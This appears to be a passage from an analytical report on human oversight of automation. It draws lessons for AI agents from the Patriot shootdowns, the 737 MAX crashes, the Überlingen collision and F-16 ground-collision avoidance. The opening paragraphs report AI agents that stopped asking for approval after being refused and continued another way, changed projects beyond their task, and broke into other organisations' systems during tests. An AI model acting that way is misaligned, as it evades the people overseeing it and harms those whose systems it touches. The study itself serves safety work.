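People can also approve or refuse only the actions that are submitted to them. One user interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and continued another way, and the user could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, but the agent changed other projects too. It had permission to make those changes, and no approval request appeared.

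In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed more serious cases, in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. Even attentive approvers cannot refuse a request they never receive, so limits on an agent's access have to hold whether or not it asks for approval, and somebody has to check what it did. Only 20% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

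## Accident investigations in air defence and aviation

Accident investigators try to work out what people knew when they made a decision and what would have happened if they had decided otherwise, which logs of approvals seldom show. They have radar tracks, flight recorders and recorded conversations, and they may spend two years on events that lasted a minute. The systems in the cases below followed fixed rules, but in each case people had very little time to decide whether to go along with a machine.

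### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. The batteries were there to intercept ballistic missiles, but they could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait at night. The battery's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight path and other features, including a failure to answer an electronic "friend or foe" signal. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of anti-radiation missile in use around the world. The Tornado's descent matched them, and the aircraft's equipment did not answer the signal.

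The battery's crew saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile was heading straight at them, and they had little to check it against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They also had no codes for the simpler of the two friend-or-foe signals, the one that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's crew had set their friend-or-foe switches correctly and did not know that the equipment had failed, probably because a loss of power had triggered no warning in the cockpit.

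The battery's crew had authority to fire or hold fire, and about a minute to decide. The rules of engagement allowed them to defend themselves. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but waiting could have killed them if the Tornado had been a missile. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms.

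The inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the broad criteria, the training, the battery's isolation and the fault in the Tornado. The US investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

More people took part in the decision to fire on the F/A-18 eleven days later, but this did not prevent the mistake. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that one battery mistook the aircraft for a missile and told a command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then identified it as a missile too. Each report made the operators more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch. Both batteries were using the same kind of system,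 so their agreement was weak evidence that the target was a missile.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It judged the missile defence a substantial success because the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and almost certainly stopped at least eight. But Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks, whereas in this war coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

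The share of alarms that are false depends partly on how many real missiles there are. Suppose, hypothetically, that the system mistakes one friendly sortie in 1,000 for a missile. With 41,000 sorties and nine real missiles, it raises 41 false alarms and nine true ones, so 82% of its alarms are false. With the same number of sorties and 900 real missiles, only about 4% are false. A crew trained to trust the system would be right to do so only in the second war, even though the system is equally accurate in both.

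The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to support it. It also called for better links between air defence systems, safe return corridors for aircraft, and repairs to the encrypted friend-or-foe system, which had already performed badly in many exercises. These other measures seem at least as important, because the crew that shot down the Tornado already had the final decision but lacked a good reason to doubt the symbol on the screen.

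### The Boeing 737 MAX

The pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners had many signs that something was wrong, but the signs suggested several different problems. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing all 157.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both investigations. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), which relies on the preliminary accident reports, describes MCAS, the system involved. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions. MCAS adjusted the tail to bring the nose down when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle.

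Pilots could stop or reverse MCAS's nose-down commands with switches on the control wheel. But the override was temporary, because MCAS acted again five seconds later if the sensor still showed a steep angle.

On both flights the left sensor gave a false reading, about 20 degrees higher than the right-hand sensor on the Lion Air flight and 59 degrees higher on the Ethiopian flight. The same error set off other warnings. The captain's control column shook, warning of an imminent stall, and the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. The crews had no tool that showed which problem to deal with first.

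The Lion Air pilots had several minutes to respond, but only in very short intervals, because MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. They countered each push until the last few, which they only partly corrected.

The Ethiopian pilots discussed a pair of cutout switches after the second activation and then apparently used them. These switches disconnected MCAS, but they also disconnected the electric controls the pilots had been using to correct its effects, so the pilots could then adjust the trim only by hand. The aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before the crash, the electric controls briefly worked again, which suggests that someone had switched them back on. MCAS acted once more five seconds later.

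The pilots formally had full authority over MCAS throughout. After the Lion Air crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had ordered a flight manual change that described the symptoms and told pilots to leave the switches at cutout. But when the Ethiopian crew switched MCAS off, they also lost the easiest way to undo what it had already done.

Another crew had met the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight and landed safely. Their captain noticed that the aircraft kept trimming itself nose-down, and moved the switches to cutout. When he switched the system back on, the problem returned almost at once, which showed that he had found the right system. He cut it out again, and the crew flew the rest of the way on manual trim. After landing he told an engineer about three warnings, but the NTSB's account of what he reported does not mention the automatic trimming or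 the switches that had stopped it.

The NTSB focused on how Boeing had assessed the hazard beforehand. Boeing had assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, counter it immediately without exceptional skill, and follow memorised procedures. When Boeing tested the failure with pilots in a simulator, it reproduced only the movement of the tail and not the false sensor reading that might cause it, so the control column did not shake and the displays did not show conflicting readings. On this basis Boeing classified the hazard as "major", rather than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

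The NTSB concluded that these assumptions did not adequately allow for the effect of many simultaneous warnings on pilots. Its seven recommendations asked the FAA to:

- make Boeing reassess the MAX with every warning that could accompany such a failure, and correct the design, procedures or training where necessary
- require the same for other airliners, and alert foreign regulators
- develop sound methods for testing assumptions about how pilots will respond, and write them into the certification rules
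- set standards for tools that show pilots which action comes first, and then require airliners to have them.

The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that the crews had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA assumed they would, and that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions. Safety cases often rely on a human override that nobody has tested under the conditions in which people will need it. The report is much better evidence of this weakness than of how well these pilots flew. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act leaves room for the same mistake.

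### The Überlingen collision

A Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots collided near Überlingen in southern Germany on the night of 1 July 2002, killing everyone on board both aircraft. They were flying on crossing routes at 36,000 feet, and a controller in Zurich was responsible for both.

Each aircraft had a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS). The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* explains that TCAS exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and estimates how soon they will be closest. At this height it warns the pilots when that moment is less than 48 seconds away. At 35 seconds it issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb or descend. The two units coordinate, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The designers expected pilots to respond within five seconds, without asking the controller.

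The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute from recordings:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, just as the Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down |
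| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent to the controller |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew saw the other aircraft on their display and discussed it for more than a minute and a half before the first warning. The controller knew less than they did because his equipment did not show him what TCAS had advised, and the Boeing's crew reported their descent while he was dealing with a third aircraft at another workstation. He was working alone because his colleague was resting. Maintenance had disabled his visual collision alert and his telephone line, and a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the danger tried three times to call him but could not get through. He also told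 the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was ahead to the right, when it was on the left.

The crews had 36 seconds between the first resolution advisory and the collision. The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official duties on the flight, pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb. The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down.

The pilots could physically follow either instruction, but their manuals differed on which took priority. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional one. The Boeing operator's manual instructed pilots to follow TCAS. According to the FAA's account, the investigators concluded that both crews had followed the procedures they had learned.

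The BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the advice of TCAS. It also blamed incomplete and partly contradictory international rules, and a Swiss air navigation company that had for years tolerated having only one controller working at night.

### Why overruling one machine was worse than ignoring it

Descending was a reasonable plan for the Tupolev as long as the Boeing stayed level. TCAS changed that, as a simplified example shows. Suppose both aircraft start at the same height, and any climb or descent is at 1,500 feet per minute for 30 seconds, or 750 feet in total.

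| Tupolev | Boeing | Vertical gap |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs, following TCAS | Descends, following TCAS | 1,500 feet |
| Stays level | Descends, following TCAS | 750 feet |
| Descends, following the controller | Stays level | 750 feet |
| Descends, following the controller | Descends, following TCAS | None |

The controller's plan and the TCAS plan would each have separated the aircraft, but one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS, which put them on the same path. The Tupolev would have been safer if its crew had done nothing. To overrule TCAS safely, someone would have had to redirect both aircraft, and nobody had the information to do that. TCAS can also reverse its advice during an encounter, but here it only strengthened its original advice to each crew.

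A rule that everyone must obey the controller could also have kept the two crews consistent. The investigators preferred to give TCAS priority because it issues a resolution advisory only when other safeguards, including the controller, have proved inadequate, and by then there is no time for discussion. In October 2002 the BFU asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets the worldwide rules, to state that resolution advisories take priority over controllers' instructions. Responding to the final report, the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol said that the advisories take precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

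A similar collision had almost happened over Japan in January 2001, when a controller confused two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend. The 747's TCAS then issued an advisory to climb, but its crew kept descending, while the crew of a DC-10 followed their own TCAS advisory to descend. The pilots could see each other's aircraft and swerved in time, though the manoeuvre seriously injured nine people on the 747. Japanese investigators also urged ICAO to emphasise that pilots should always follow these advisories, but their recommendations came soon after the collision over Überlingen.

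### When the machine takes the controls

Even under the clarified rule, TCAS only advises the pilot, who still flies the aircraft. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, the earlier example of reversed authority, briefly flies the aircraft itself and then returns control to the pilot.

Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, says the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. Its first save came in a steep strafing dive, and a programme manager told Air Force Magazine that it acted "at the very last possible second". In another case, described by Edwards Air Force Base, a student pilot lost consciousness under high g-forces. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the system detected an imminent crash, took over and rolled the aircraft upright.

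The system starts without pilot input, but the pilot can override it, according to Defence Blog. That lets an alert pilot refuse a manoeuvre that would be a mistake. Acting late also protects the pilot's authority, because the pilot keeps flying until almost the last moment when anyone could prevent the crash.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) says the system is being expanded and upgraded but doesn't update the count.

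The laboratory also says that three-quarters of F-16 deaths happen when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. That is a developer's estimate, and the published counts cover only saves, so they do not show how often the system acted when it shouldn't have. Still, about a dozen pilots would probably have died if the system had needed their consent to act.

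The F-16's automatic ground-avoidance system prevents a crash that the pilot almost never wants, and it does so with one short manoeuvre. MCAS also moved the controls without the pilots' approval, but it acted on a false sensor reading and kept acting after the pilots had corrected it. The F-16 system's success therefore does not show that machines should generally have final authority in an emergency.

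### When human authority was real

The Defense Science Board recommended more human control over Patriot, while the BFU recommended giving pilots less discretion over whether to follow TCAS. Both recommendations make sense because the people involved had access to different information. A Patriot crew with good communications could have known about friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified, but the controller at Überlingen could not see the instructions that the two aircraft's TCAS units had coordinated.

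Time mattered in every case, but the number of minutes was a poor measure of it, because people need enough uninterrupted time to find out what is wrong. The Lion Air pilots had longer than the Patriot crew or the Tupolev's crew, but they spent that time countering one nose-down movement after another.

Operators also need information that does not come from the machine they are judging. The captain on the earlier Lion Air flight got some by switching the system back on and watching what happened. The Patriot crew could not run a similar test, and their only other evidence, the lack of a response on the friend-or-foe equipment, supported the computer's mistake.

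The crews all seem to have had little practice at the decisions they faced. The Patriot crew had trained mainly on general threats, and nobody in the Tupolev's cockpit had rehearsed whole flights in a simulator, a standard way for crews to learn to handle problems together. Bainbridge warned of this lack of practice in "Ironies of Automation".

A crew that refuses also needs a safe alternative. The Tupolev's crew had a good one, climbing, but their manual discouraged it. The Patriot crew's alternative was to wait and perhaps die. The Ethiopian crew could disconnect MCAS but then had to recover from its effects with less help than before. The earlier Lion Air crew came closest to having everything they needed, though the NTSB does not explain why they succeeded and the next crew did not.

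### What accident reports leave out

Investigators mostly study failures. Suppose a missile system raises two false alarms in one war, and its crews fire both times. In another war it raises 100, and crews hold fire on 98 of them. Each war leaves two shootdowns to investigate, although human authority prevented none in the first war and 98 in the second. The Defense Science Board's summary counts the friendly aircraft that Patriot shot down but not the times that crews correctly held fire.

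Investigators described the crew's success on the earlier Lion Air flight in detail because the same aircraft crashed on its next flight. Without the crash, there might be little record of that success beyond an entry in a maintenance log. These reports therefore can't show how often people successfully overrule machines, and a reader who knows only the accidents will probably underestimate how often this happens.

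Accident investigations don't show how much each cause mattered. The British inquiry found that eight factors contributed to the loss of the Tornado. Removing any one of several might have prevented it, but the inquiry could not test this. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed, and its full report is classified. Knowing the outcome also makes the right choice look more obvious than it was to a crew with a minute to decide.

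### Lessons that depend on older machines

Some conclusions hold only because these systems were simple. "Always follow the advisory" is a good rule for TCAS because it gives a few kinds of advice about one danger and coordinates them by a standard procedure. The rule would not suit a language model that advises on anything and may be wrong in ways its makers have not foreseen. Boeing could have simulated a false sensor reading along with the warnings it caused, but the developers of a coding agent cannot list every mistake it might make. They therefore have even less basis for assuming that a user will notice a mistake in time.

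Newer systems may also be better at explaining their behaviour. A message to the Lion Air pilots that the left sensor was probably wrong, and that this was why the nose kept dropping, would have removed much of their confusion, but a wrong explanation presented with high confidence could have added to it.

Newer technology does not remove the limits that people faced in these cases. A developer supervising an AI agent also needs time, evidence from outside the agent, practice and a safe way to refuse. Overruling only one party may become more dangerous as people use several agents at once. Suppose two coding agents agree that one will copy a table to a new database and the other will then delete the original at midnight. The developer notices a problem and stops the first agent before it copies the table. If nothing informs the second agent, it deletes the only copy.
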